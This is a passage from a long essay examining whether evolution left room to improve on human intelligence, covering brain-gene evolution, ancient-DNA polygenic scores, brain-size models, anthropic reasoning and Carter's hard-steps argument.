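Genes can provide more direct evidence. Some mutations in a gene change the protein it encodes, while others are silent. Biologists divide the rate at which protein-changing mutations have accumulated between species by the rate for silent ones, after allowing for how many of each could occur. This ratio, called dN/dS, should be close to 1 if changes to the protein don't affect fitness. A lower ratio means selection has removed many of the changes, and a ratio well above 1 suggests selection has favoured them.

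Ma, Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Network-based analysis reveals genetic diversity of human-brain expressed genes*, compared humans with macaques for 13,522 genes active in both species' brains. Three-quarters of the ratios were 0.4 or lower, so selection mostly preserved the existing proteins. They picked out 450 genes (3.3%) with unusually high ratios, but their cut-off works out at 0.88, which is below 1. A gene could exceed it because selection on it had relaxed, without any beneficial mutations.

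A gene's activity in the brain is also a poor sign that it affects thinking. The fast-evolving genes include many for immune defence and metabolism, and one of Ma and colleagues' examples belongs to the Rh blood-group system. The comparison combines changes on the human and macaque branches and leaves out changes in the DNA that switches genes on and off. So it gives evidence of strong selection to keep brain proteins working, but provides little evidence about selection for greater intelligence in humans.

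### Ancient DNA and scores for schooling

To look for selection on thinking itself, researchers need to know which genetic variants affect it. They use genome-wide association studies, which test millions of variants in many people for links with a trait. The trait is often the amount of schooling, because so many people can report it. According to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, the first large study, in 2013, found three variants in about 125,000 people. These accounted for about 0.02% of the differences in schooling. Later studies with up to 3 million people found thousands of variants. Researchers add up a person's variants, weighted by their estimated effects, to get a polygenic score.

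Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, calculated such scores for ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They used DNA from 15,836 people who lived during the past 18,000 years and from 6,438 modern people. They tested whether each variant had become steadily more or less common, beyond what chance and population mixing could explain. They found 479 places in the genome with a probability of directional selection above 99%.

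Over 10,000 years, the average genetic score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the increase occurred more than 2,000 years ago. These are standard deviations of the score, not of intelligence. If the score accounted for 5% of the variation in test results, a rise of 0.74 would correspond to √0.05 × 0.74, or about 0.17, standard deviations of test results. That would be about 2.5 IQ points over 330 to 400 generations, or less than a hundredth of a point per generation. Variants that the score misses could have added to this.

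Ancestry and environment can easily produce false results in such studies. If one group has had more schooling for social reasons and also happens to carry certain variants that don't affect schooling, an association study may still link those variants to schooling. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* adds that parents' genes can influence a child's education through the parents' own education, and that people tend to have children with partners who resemble them. All of this can bias conclusions about natural selection, sometimes by a lot. Before correcting for ancestry, Akbari and colleagues found overwhelming evidence that the score for height had changed (*P* = 7×10<sup>−159</sup>). After the correction, the evidence was no longer significant (*P* = 0.21).

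The rise in the schooling score remained after the same correction. It also remained when the researchers recalculated the score with effects estimated in East Asians, whose population history is different enough that the same errors should not recur (*P* = 0.00007). Family studies, which separate the effects of a person's own genes from those of the parents' genes, also found a rise, but the evidence was weaker (*P* = 0.016 to 0.029 in three tests). Errors about ancestry therefore probably don't explain the whole rise, but the family studies are too small to show how much of it is real.

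Even if all of it is real, selection may not have favoured intelligence. The variants that raise scores for schooling, income and intelligence overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes. Selection for a healthier metabolism could therefore have raised the schooling score as a correlated response, the case shown in the first row of the table for Lande's equation. Akbari and colleagues could not tell whether selection had acted on the cognitive or the non-cognitive part of the schooling score, and they found no trend in the score for brain volume.

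Akbari and colleagues found much clearer signs of selection on immunity. The variants under selection contributed 5.7 times as much as comparable variants to differences in blood, immune and inflammatory traits. For mental, psychiatric and nervous traits the figure was 0.99, which means no excess. This could support Bostrom's claim, but Akbari and colleagues suggest that so many variants affect the brain that selection on each one may be too weak to detect. The trends for intelligence, income and schooling disappeared only after the researchers removed between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome.

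The same study found that directional selection caused only 2.16% of the changes in the frequency of genetic variants. This figure compares steady selection on all traits with chance and fluctuating selection. It is not an estimate of Bostrom's small portion, because it does not compare selection on intelligence with selection on anything else.

Hawks points out further limits. The variants in a score are often only located near the ones that affect the trait, and which variants are inherited together differs between populations, so a score based on living people may not mean the same thing for ancient ones. The method also assumes that selection on each variant stayed constant, so it will probably miss cases in which the strength or direction changed substantially. Akbari and colleagues note one such change in Iceland, where selection over the past century lowered the schooling score, the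 reverse of the long-term trend.

The ancient DNA makes it likely that selection has recently changed how common some variants related to thinking are, at least in one part of the world, though slowly and perhaps as a side effect. We can learn little from it about how the human brain became so large. In The Debrief's *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*, David Reich, one of the study's senior researchers, regrets that ancient DNA cannot reach the period between 1 and 2 million years ago, which he considers the most important in human evolution. His team measured these scores over 10,000 years, about 0.13% of the time since the split from chimpanzees.

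## Finding what enlarged the human brain and what limits it

The human brain reached its present size long before the oldest genomes Reich's team studied, so ancient DNA cannot show whether selection for intelligence enlarged it. Researchers instead compare living species, work backwards from fossils, or model how animals grow to see which conditions produce a human-sized brain. Two such studies reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether selection acted on brain size at all.

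### Ecological, social and cultural explanations

Most explanations start with a problem that a better brain helps to solve. According to ecological hypotheses, brains grew because human ancestors depended on food that was hard to find, store or process. According to social hypotheses, they grew because living with other people was difficult and involved cooperating, forming alliances, deceiving rivals and detecting deception. Rivals can become cleverer too, so this kind of selection might turn into an arms race. According to cultural hypotheses, brains grew because people benefited from teaching and learning from others, which bring larger rewards as a group accumulates more knowledge.

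Researchers usually test these ideas by looking for traits that accompany large brains across living species, while allowing for shared ancestry. They compare brain size with diet to test the ecological idea, with group size or the frequency of deception to test the social one, and with reports of social learning to test the cultural one. The results conflict. Robin Dunbar linked neocortex size in primates to group size, but DeCasien, Williams and Higham reported in 2017 that diet predicts primate brain size and sociality does not.

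Even a consistent correlation would not establish the cause. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, point out that large groups could favour bigger brains, or bigger brains could make larger groups possible. A correlation also doesn't explain why the brain grew to about 1.3 kg in women and not to half or twice that. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, compares the method to studying racing cars by correlating engine size with weight and shape. An engineer would instead use the laws of physics to calculate which combinations of features work best, and McElreath thinks biologists should do something similar with brains.

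### A model of the growing brain

González-Forero and Gardner built a model of this kind, and González-Forero extended it in his 2024 study. It follows a female from birth:

1. Her body mass and her success at obtaining energy set her energy budget.
2. She spends part of the budget on maintaining her tissues and the rest on growth. At each age, her genes divide the energy for growth among her brain, her ovarian follicles (which hold developing eggs) and the rest of her body.
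3. Her brain uses some of its energy to learn skills and remember them.
4. She uses these skills to obtain more energy, which increases her budget.
5. The amount of follicle tissue she has at each age determines how many offspring she produces.

Brain tissue costs 313 megajoules per kilogram per year to maintain, compared with 30 for ordinary body tissue and 2,697 for follicles. A larger brain therefore raises the number of offspring only if its skills bring in more energy than it uses. That depends on which challenges the female faces when she tries to obtain energy:

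| Challenge | Example | Usual effect on brain size in the model | Share that best fits *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Foraging alone | Increases it | 60% |
| Cooperative | Foraging with a partner | Decreases it | 30% |
| Competition between individuals | Outsmarting another individual | Increases or decreases it, depending on the returns from learning | 0% |
| Competition between groups | Two partners outsmarting two others | Decreases it, but shrinks the body more | 10% |

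In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller because each partner can rely on the other's skills instead of spending energy to acquire her own. Competition starts arms races, but they don't produce stable brains and bodies of human size. As rivals improve, each extra skill brings in less energy, until a large brain is no longer worth growing and females put their energy into reproducing early. An ecological challenge, such as opening a nut, doesn't get harder when others become better at it.

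The returns from learning matter as much as the challenges. Brains of human size evolve only if young people keep getting noticeably better at obtaining energy as they gain skills. If each new skill helps much less than the last, brains stay smaller. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have kept the returns high, since a child surrounded by skilled adults has more worth learning. But they set the learning curve by hand instead of modeling culture, so their support for the cultural hypothesis is an interpretation of one assumption.

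The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo* and, less accurately, of *Australopithecus afarensis* when the researchers change only the mix of challenges, the learning curve and the way partners' skills combine. The good fit is not very surprising, because they could adjust three independent proportions and two other settings to match two measurements per species. The model could still have failed, since many mixtures produce bodies that are too small or no brain growth at all. In the 2018 version, the mixture that fitted adult humans also gave roughly the right ages for childhood and adolescence, which the researchers had not used to choose it. The 2024 version matches human development less well, as its females grow too slowly and become fertile before their last growth spurt instead of after it.

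### Growth without direct selection on the brain

The 2018 version calculated only the end result of evolution, while González-Forero's newer version follows the change over time. He first let australopithecine-sized animals evolve under the conditions that fitted *A. afarensis*, with much cooperation and steeply falling returns from learning. Then he switched to the conditions that fitted *Homo sapiens*. Brains and bodies immediately grew to about the size of *Homo habilis*'s, because the same genes now had different effects. Evolution then took the brain from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg and the body from about 30 to 50 kg. If each mutation takes 500 generations of 23 years to spread, 300 steps represent about 3.4 million years.

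Leaving out a factor for the supply of mutations, the change in brain size at a given age is

Δ*b* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *L<sub>j</sub>β<sub>j</sub>*

Here *β<sub>j</sub>* is the direct selection on follicles at age *j*, and *L<sub>j</sub>* measures how strongly inherited differences in brain size are associated with differences in follicles at that age. The equation has no term for direct selection on the brain, so the brain would not evolve if every *L<sub>j</sub>* were zero. At the start, *L<sub>j</sub>* is negative for young ages and slightly positive for later ones. A female who puts more energy into her brain as a child has fewer follicles when young, but her skills later bring in enough energy for her to have more. Selection on fertility late in life therefore enlarges the brain.

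The simulation leaves out a great deal. It contains only females, who reproduce by cloning, and mutations are rare and have tiny effects. Newborns cannot evolve larger brains. The chance of surviving each year is constant, so being clever doesn't help a female survive, for example by avoiding leopards or finding clean water. The change in living conditions is an input, so the simulation doesn't explain why human ancestors came to face more ecological challenges than other apes did. González-Forero says the simulation shows why a human-sized brain could have evolved but has not established why it did.

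The starting point also affects the model's outcome. Under the conditions that fit humans, ancestors with small bodies can lose their brains entirely, while ancestors with larger bodies evolve human-sized ones. When the challenges are purely ecological, ancestors do not need large bodies at the start. If real evolution was as sensitive to its starting point, the right challenges alone would not have guaranteed a large brain.

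### Working backwards from fossils

Grabowski (2016), in *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?*, used Lande's equation in reverse. Given the changes in two traits and a table *G* of how they vary together, one can calculate the direct selection that would have produced those changes:

*β* = *G*<sup>−1</sup>Δ*z*

Here *G*<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of *G*. Grabowski used measurements of living people and chimpanzees and, in one version, of human twins to estimate how brain and body mass vary together. Between *A. afarensis* and early *Homo erectus*, average brain mass rose by 68%, from 462 to 775 g, and body mass by 30%, from 39 to 51 kg. He found that selection for larger brains could by itself explain both increases, because some genes affect both traits.

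On a logarithmic scale, brain mass grew by 0.52 and body mass by 0.27. Selection on the brain alone can explain both increases if the genes that enlarge the brain enlarge the body about half as much. If body mass varied twice as much as brain mass on this scale, a genetic correlation of only 0.26 would be enough. In the version based on twins, the genetic link was so strong that selection had to act against larger bodies to keep them from growing more than they did.

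This method also relies on large assumptions. Grabowski included only two traits, and he used living people and chimpanzees to represent species that lived millions of years ago. He found that brain and body are linked about as closely in humans as in other primates, which supports the substitution but doesn't prove it.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they hold different things constant. Grabowski tested whether a larger brain raised fitness among individuals with the same body mass. González-Forero's model compares individuals with the same number of follicles, and among them a larger brain cannot raise fitness, because follicles are the only thing that affects fitness in the model. In the same way, speed makes no difference to fitness among cheetahs with equal survival and equal numbers of cubs. The absence of direct selection on the brain therefore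 follows from how González-Forero defined fitness, not from fossil evidence.

González-Forero also calculated what he calls total selection, which includes a trait's effects through later development. Total selection favoured larger brains at every age at the start of the simulation, and it still favoured greater skill by the end. He warns that this measure mixes selection with the constraints of development, but it is closer to what people ordinarily mean by selection for intelligence.

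If Grabowski is right, selection on brain size was strong in the human lineage, and Bostrom's "small portion" is true of life as a whole but misleading about human ancestors. Even then, brain mass is not the same as intelligence, and his method cannot show why larger brains were useful. If González-Forero is right, the brain more than doubled in size with no direct selection on it. A small share of direct selection would then not show that evolution had neglected intelligence or left easy gains for engineers. The best support for Bostrom's claim would be evidence that brains grew as a side effect of something unrelated to thinking, such as larger bodies. Grabowski's results suggest instead that bodies grew partly as a side effect of larger brains.

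### Why brains are not larger

Humans seem to have gained more neurons without needing a new kind of brain. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, estimates that the human cortex has about 8 billion more neurons than that of other great apes. A fetus makes its cortical neurons in about 112 days, so it must make nearly 3 million extra neurons an hour. Lancaster thinks humans probably start with more neuron-producing cells and make neurons for longer, while the layers of the cortex stay the same. If development can add neurons this way, the demands of a larger brain may be what stops it from adding more.

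**Energy** use is the most obvious drawback of a large brain. A 1.3 kg brain uses 313 megajoules per kilogram a year, which comes to 407 megajoules, or about 270 kilocalories a day. Another 50 kg of body tissue, at 30 megajoules per kilogram, uses 1,500 megajoules a year. The brain therefore accounts for 21% of the total, and doubling its size would raise the total by about a fifth, even in famines. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) puts the brain's share at 20–25% in humans, 8–10% in other primates and 3–5% in most other mammals. Human ancestors may have met this need by cooking, which gets more energy out of food and allows a smaller gut.

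Supplying oxygen may be a separate problem. Luppi and colleagues propose that parts of the human cortex outgrew their blood supply and now get some of their energy without oxygen. Each molecule of glucose then yields only 2 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, compared with 30 to 38 with oxygen. They also think that low oxygen helps these regions keep changing through learning.

**Birth** is a more doubtful limit. Human newborns have less than 25% of their adult brain size, compared with 35–40% in chimpanzees. The traditional explanation is that walking upright narrowed the birth canal, so babies had to be born with small, unfinished brains. But *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* (Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues, 2023) compared 140 species of placental mammals and found that the percentage is low mainly because human brains grow so much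 after birth. Newborns' brains are about the size expected for a primate, while adult brains are far larger than expected. The birth canal may still limit the size of a newborn's head, but adult brains could grow well beyond that limit because most of their growth comes later.

That growth takes time, during which a child depends on others. McElreath notes that the human brain stops growing by age ten, long before the body does, and that building it seems to delay the body's growth. If 97% of children survive each year and a larger brain delays adulthood by three years, only 91% of the children who would otherwise have become adults do so. The larger brain then has to raise the number of offspring per adult by almost 10% just to make up for this loss.

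Larger brains also have longer connections. If a brain doubles in volume without changing shape, distances within it grow by 26%. To carry signals across it in the same time, a nerve fibre has to conduct 26% faster. In fibres insulated with myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so the fibre must be 26% thicker as well as 26% longer, which doubles its volume. If the number of long fibres also doubles, together they need four times the space in a brain that is only twice as large. Brains can avoid some of this extra wiring by processing more information locally, but then distant regions share less of it.

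**Mental trade-offs** could limit intelligence even if energy and space cost nothing. Consider a woman who picks berries from many similar bushes. In *t* minutes she finds a fraction *t*/(*t* + 4) of the berries on a bush, and she needs four minutes to walk to the next one. Her harvest, in bushes per minute, is

*t*/(*t* + 4)<sup>2</sup>

The berry picker gathers the most overall when she leaves each bush after four minutes, with half its berries. If she concentrates on each bush for three times as long, she gathers 25% less, so better concentration is not always an advantage. In a 2005 experiment by Randall, Shneerson and File, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. Memory can also be too good. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit, but who found faces hard to remember because he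 noticed how they changed with every expression.

Such trade-offs probably don't explain most differences between living people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which wouldn't happen if gains in one ability usually came at the expense of another. Trade-offs could still matter in minds far above the present range.

### When engineers can improve on an evolved design

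Most of these limits reflect evolutionary tradeoffs made under past conditions, and the balance can change. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned this idea into a test for proposed human enhancements, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a change would be an improvement, why haven't people already evolved that way? They accept three kinds of answer.

Some of the conditions that limited brain size may have changed. The brain uses about 60% of a newborn's energy, which was dangerous when food was scarce, but many parents can now easily provide enough food. Surgeons can also deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. An intervention that moderately increased brain growth before birth might therefore have been harmful in the past but be useful now. The case for reducing sleep with drugs is weaker, because sleep has poorly understood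 functions besides saving energy.

People may also want traits that selection did not favour. Greater mathematical ability might improve someone's life even if it meant they had fewer children. Bostrom and Sandberg add that we should then be able to explain how the ability would have lowered fitness. If nobody can think of a plausible way, increasing the ability may have a serious side effect that nobody has noticed.

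Finally, evolution may have been unable to make the change. Cells cannot build silicon chips. Evolution also gets stuck where every small step makes things worse, even if a large one would help. A person might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection cannot remove it gradually. There may also have been too little time. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% to 50% of a population, while one with a 10% advantage needs only 92 generations. They describe these mutations as recessive, but the figures fit mutations for which each copy helps. A recessive mutation helps only those who inherit two copies, and with a 0.1% advantage it would need about 10 million generations.

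The test is useful as a warning, but passing it only removes one reason to expect failure and doesn't show that an intervention will succeed. The test also narrows the claim that engineers can do better than evolution. They don't have to be better designers in general, as long as they have different aims, materials or conditions. For example, the birth canal doesn't limit the size of a machine.

### Did humans merely get there first?

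Bostrom's claim that humans are the "stupidest possible" species able to start a technological civilization also assumes that civilization began so soon after people became intelligent enough to start one that their intelligence had no time to rise much further.

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. The interval is roughly 11,500 generations of 25 years, which Bostrom and Sandberg's calculation suggests is long enough for a mutation with a 0.1% advantage to become common. If selection favoured intelligence throughout this period, the first farmers should have been more intelligent than the first *Homo sapiens*. If it did not, intelligence had probably reached the point where its disadvantages balanced its benefits, and lack of time does not explain why it stopped increasing.

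The history of farming counts against a reply Bostrom could make, that people crossed the minimum only shortly before they began to farm. People in the Near East, New Guinea and the Americas began to farm independently, all within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The ancestors of New Guineans had separated from those of Near Eastern farmers around 50,000 years ago. It would be a strange coincidence if each population had crossed the minimum separately at nearly the same time. More likely, their common ancestors were already intelligent enough, and people began to farm only once they had a stable climate, denser populations or more knowledge.

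That implies a delay of about 40,000 years, or 1,600 generations, which is enough time for a mutation with a 1% advantage to become common but not one with a 0.1% advantage. Humans may therefore have been only slightly above the minimum when they began to farm, unless selection for intelligence was strong or they had crossed the minimum much earlier.

Brain size suggests that hominins might have crossed the minimum intelligence for civilization much earlier. Neanderthals had an average brain volume of 1,426 mL. Grabowski lists an average brain mass of 1,287 g for *Homo heidelbergensis*, which lived between about 600,000 and 100,000 years ago, compared with 1,299 g for his sample of living people. If a brain of this size is enough, at least two other species crossed the minimum without starting a civilization, so civilization does not quickly follow. If it is not enough, the minimum depends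 on something brain size does not measure, such as how the brain is organized or how well people learn from one another. Both species had heavier bodies than living people, so their relative brain size was lower, but it is unclear whether that made them less intelligent.

The fossils also don't show brains still growing as farming approached. The fossil *Homo sapiens* in Miller and colleagues' study had larger brains, on average, than living people. Differences in sampling and measurement may explain some of the decline, but it is hard to see a continuing rise. González-Forero and Gardner's model offers a way growth could have stopped: the brain's energy requirements alone keep it at about 1.3 kg under the conditions that fit humans. Intelligence could have kept rising through better brain organization, which leaves little trace in a skull.

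Variation among living people is better evidence that humans are below the biological maximum. Some healthy people have IQs of 130, and much of the difference between them and the average is inherited, so a population in which 130 was typical is at least biologically conceivable. Larger brains would account for only part of that increase. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, so size accounts for about 11% of the variation in ability.

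Variation among individuals also makes the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilization less definite. Suppose that most important inventions come from people at least three standard deviations above today's average, about one person in 740. In a species whose average was one standard deviation lower, only one in 31,600 would reach that level. For the same population size, that species would have about 1/43 as many inventors. A population 43 times as large would make up the difference, and a much longer time might too. The minimum therefore depends on how many individuals there are, how long they have and how well they preserve what they learn.

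Bostrom's claim that humans are not the smartest possible species is better supported than his claim that they are the stupidest possible species capable of starting a civilization. Human brains evolved under the demands of foraging, and there is no reason to think those demands produced the best brain for building a civilization. But the long delay before farming and the large brains of extinct relatives make it doubtful that intelligence was the last requirement for civilization to be met.

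### Does culture set a ceiling?

Miles argues in the 2024 essay *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that no species anywhere will naturally become more intelligent than humans. He describes two limits on intelligence, the first of which applies to all animals without language. Clever primates are better at cheating, so they can cooperate only in small groups, which cannot support the division of labour and shared learning that advanced thought requires. Chimpanzees and bonobos rarely live in groups of more than a hundred.

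Miles argues that humans broke through this ceiling when their brains became complex enough for shared concepts. The biologist John Maynard Smith counted the origin of language among the eight major transitions in the history of life, along with changes such as the origin of sexual reproduction. From then on, culture held groups together, and people could cooperate in thousands. Miles infers that natural selection then had nothing left to act on in human behaviour, so it could no longer raise intelligence. On this view, any other species that made the same transition would stop at the same point, with an average IQ of around 100. Maynard Smith's list does not imply this second ceiling, so Miles needs a separate argument for it.

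The weakest step is the claim that culture ends selection. Selection continues wherever inherited differences affect how many children people have, and culture often makes such differences matter. For example, when some populations began to keep cattle, selection favoured adults who could digest milk. Akbari and colleagues found many signs of selection long after people had language, including a rise in genetic scores for intelligence, though this may have been a side effect of selection on other traits. Culture can also strengthen selection for intelligence by giving good learners more to learn.

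Even if selection for intelligence did stop, it need not stop at the same level in every species. A species with clumsy limbs or a solitary way of life might need far more individual intelligence than humans did before it could build a large cooperative society, so its society would start with more intelligent members. An IQ of 100 is the average score of the human population on which psychologists standardize a test, so it cannot mark a universal limit. Without selection, intelligence would gradually fall as harmful mutations accumulated.

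Miles also mistakes a lack of selection for intelligence for a limit on intelligence. If a species stops becoming more intelligent because cleverer individuals no longer have more children, more intelligent members of that species are still possible. People could produce them deliberately, for instance by choosing among embryos.

Without its universal conclusion, the argument partly supports Bostrom. If natural selection raised intelligence only until large societies became possible, evolved species would tend to remain near the lowest level at which they could start a civilization. Miles and Bostrom would then agree about where humans stand and disagree only about whether anything can go higher. Such a ceiling would apply to minds that depend on natural selection to improve, and Miles does not extend it to machines. He worries that AI systems developed through competition, as animals were,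 would probably lack compassion.

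## Allowing for the fact that only successful planets have observers

All the evidence so far comes from one planet, and it could not have come from a planet where intelligence never evolved. This is a problem for both of Shulman and Bostrom's routes to artificial intelligence, which depend on the premise that human-level intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

Four billion years of evolution on Earth produced both sonar and intelligence. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats this as evidence about how hard sonar is to evolve, but not about how hard intelligence is. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably find ourselves on a planet without bats or dolphins. But observers will always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however hard that is, so its evolution here doesn't show that it is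 about as easy to evolve as sonar.

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely on the first:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if intelligence is easy to evolve) / (chance of the evidence if it is hard)

In the easy scenario, intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and in the hard one on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Evolved observers in either scenario will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. The chance of this observation is 1 in both scenarios, so it doesn't change the odds between them.

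This assumes that the universe is big enough for observers to exist somewhere even if intelligence is hard to evolve. If there were only 10<sup>22</sup> planets and intelligence evolved on one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, the universe would almost certainly have no observers, so the existence of any observer would be overwhelming evidence against that rate. The hard hypothesis therefore requires a universe vastly larger than the part we can see, which some cosmological theories imply.

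### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether the odds should stay the same. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows the setup, but they cannot see one another. One of them learns that her room number is between 1 and 10. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

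Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she had been drawn at random from all the observers in her reference class, the group of observers she counts herself among. Here, this is everyone God created. Before she sees her number, heads and tails are equally likely. A number from 1 to 10 is certain if the coin landed heads, but has a chance of only 10 in 1,000 if it landed tails. The probability of heads is now

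(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her own existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers like her exist. She therefore multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of people who would be in her situation. Before she sees her number, this gives ½ × 10 for heads and ½ × 1,000 for tails, so tails is 100 times as likely. Once she knows her number is between 1 and 10, only ten people could be in her situation either way, so heads and tails are equally likely.

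| Probability of heads | Before she sees her number | After she finds it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

Shulman gives an example that makes SIA attractive. A radio show tosses a coin and rings one random number from the telephone directory if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should think tails much more likely. SIA treats existing like getting the call. Opponents can reply that the listener already existed and might not have been called, whereas nobody exists beforehand, waiting to be created.

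He also mentions betting as a motive. If everyone in the rooms bets a dollar on tails at even odds before seeing their numbers, the group loses $10 if the coin landed heads and wins $1,000 if it landed tails. But this may show only that betting on tails is a good policy for the group, not that each member should believe the coin landed tails.

SSA has its own difficulty because its answer depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. If the woman includes in the class only people who already know that their room is one of the first ten, her room number gives her no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 50%.

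### Why SIA makes easy evolution almost certain

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, then under SSA, as above, our existence does not favour either hypothesis. Under SIA, easy evolution becomes 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely as hard evolution, because it produces 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers like us. Biological evidence could hardly matter after that. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if it favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve.

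SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers see what we see, so it does not necessarily favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. We live on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear. If it usually took a few million, there would be more civilizations but fewer late ones like ours. We also see no aliens, so SIA favours explanations on which civilizations are common but rarely spread through space, even for someone who initially gave those explanations a probability of only 0.1%.

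The rule can also make it nearly certain that we live in a computer simulation, if advanced civilizations could run enormous numbers of simulated people with our experiences. The number of observers would then depend mostly on how much of the universe's computing resources civilizations used. Intelligence could evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system without greatly reducing the number of observers.

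Many people object to SIA because it settles a question about biology with almost no biology. It also settles questions about cosmology this way. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) add, in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, that SIA would make it hard to reject a bizarre theory on which every planet has a colossal number of copies on "other planes".

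Defenders of SIA can accept these consequences and rely on the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Anyone else has to look for evidence in Earth's history that is not distorted by the selection effect.

### Why convergence still counts under SSA

Intelligence must have evolved at least once on any planet with observers, but sonar need not have evolved there, nor clever animals outside the observers' own ancestry. Shulman and Bostrom consider two hypotheses that are equally likely at first. On the first, 1% of planets with observers have echolocating animals, and on the second, 100% do. Since Earth has such animals, SSA makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. The same reasoning applies to the intelligence of octopuses and crows.

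Snyder-Beattie and colleagues include a second, independent success in their model of evolution. If an evolutionary change takes *β* years on average and has had *τ* years in which to happen again, the chance that it has done so at least once is

1 − *e*<sup>−*τ*/*β*</sup>

Humans and octopuses have been evolving separately for about 560 million years. If octopus-like intelligence takes 100 million years to evolve on average, the chance that it would evolve in a second lineage within those 560 million years is 99.6%. If it takes a trillion years, the chance is 0.06%. The octopus's intelligence is therefore nearly 1,800 times as likely under the shorter average as under the longer one, and our own existence does not weaken this evidence.

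A very hard step could still lie either in the evolution of the wormlike common ancestor's nervous system or between clever animals and humans. Shulman suggests that the first would be less trouble for engineers, because animals that inherited that nervous system still exist and neuroscientists can dissect them. A hard step between apes and humans would be worse, because humans would be the only example to study.

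### Carter's argument from timing

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that intelligence had taken a large part of the time available to evolve. By recent estimates, Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, until the brightening Sun makes it too hot. Humans therefore appeared about 80% of the way through a span of 5.6 billion years. Carter (2007) explains in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* that this is puzzling if we consider evolution only on our own planet. The time intelligence takes to evolve depends on biology, while the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be similar.

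He compared the time that intelligence typically needs with the time a planet stays habitable:

- If intelligence typically needs much less time, most civilizations should appear early in their planet's life, and ours did not.
- If it needs about the same time, two unrelated processes happen to match, which would be a coincidence.
- If it needs much more time, most planets never produce it. The few that do must produce it before they become uninhabitable, so their observers see roughly the match that we see.

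Carter chose the last explanation and concluded that civilizations like ours are rare. His argument assumes that we have no idea whether intelligence typically takes a million years or a trillion trillion before we look at the dates. Someone with good biological reasons to expect several billion years would not find the match surprising.

Carter called an evolutionary change "hard" if it is unlikely in the time available, meaning that its expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. His example is throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen, where the chance is about one in four.

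### What hard steps look like to the successful

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, worked out what a series of such steps would look like to the observers it produced. Imagine someone who has to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. With unlimited time, it would be obvious which lock was the hardest.

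Suppose each person has only an hour for all five locks, and we hear only from those who succeed. One successful set of times, in order, is 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks are still recognizable, but the times for the other three are similar, although one of those locks is a hundred times as hard as another. Even if the last lock took a million years to open on average, the people who succeeded would still open it in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

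To see why, suppose a step takes *β* years on average, and *β* is much longer than the habitable time *T*. The chance that it happens in any given year is then about 1/*β*, early or late. The chance of completing *n* such steps in order by time *t* is approximately

*t<sup>n</sup>* / (*n*! *β*<sub>1</sub>*β*<sub>2</sub>…*β<sub>n</sub>*)

A planet succeeds if it completes them by time *T*, and the chance of that is the same expression with *T* in place of *t*. Dividing one by the other gives the share of successful planets that have finished by time *t*:

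(*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The waiting times cancel, so from the date at which intelligence appeared we can learn something about how many steps there were, but not about how hard they were. On average, successful planets complete all *n* steps with *T*/(*n* + 1) years left, because the steps and the time remaining divide the habitable period, *T*, into *n* + 1 parts of equal average length.

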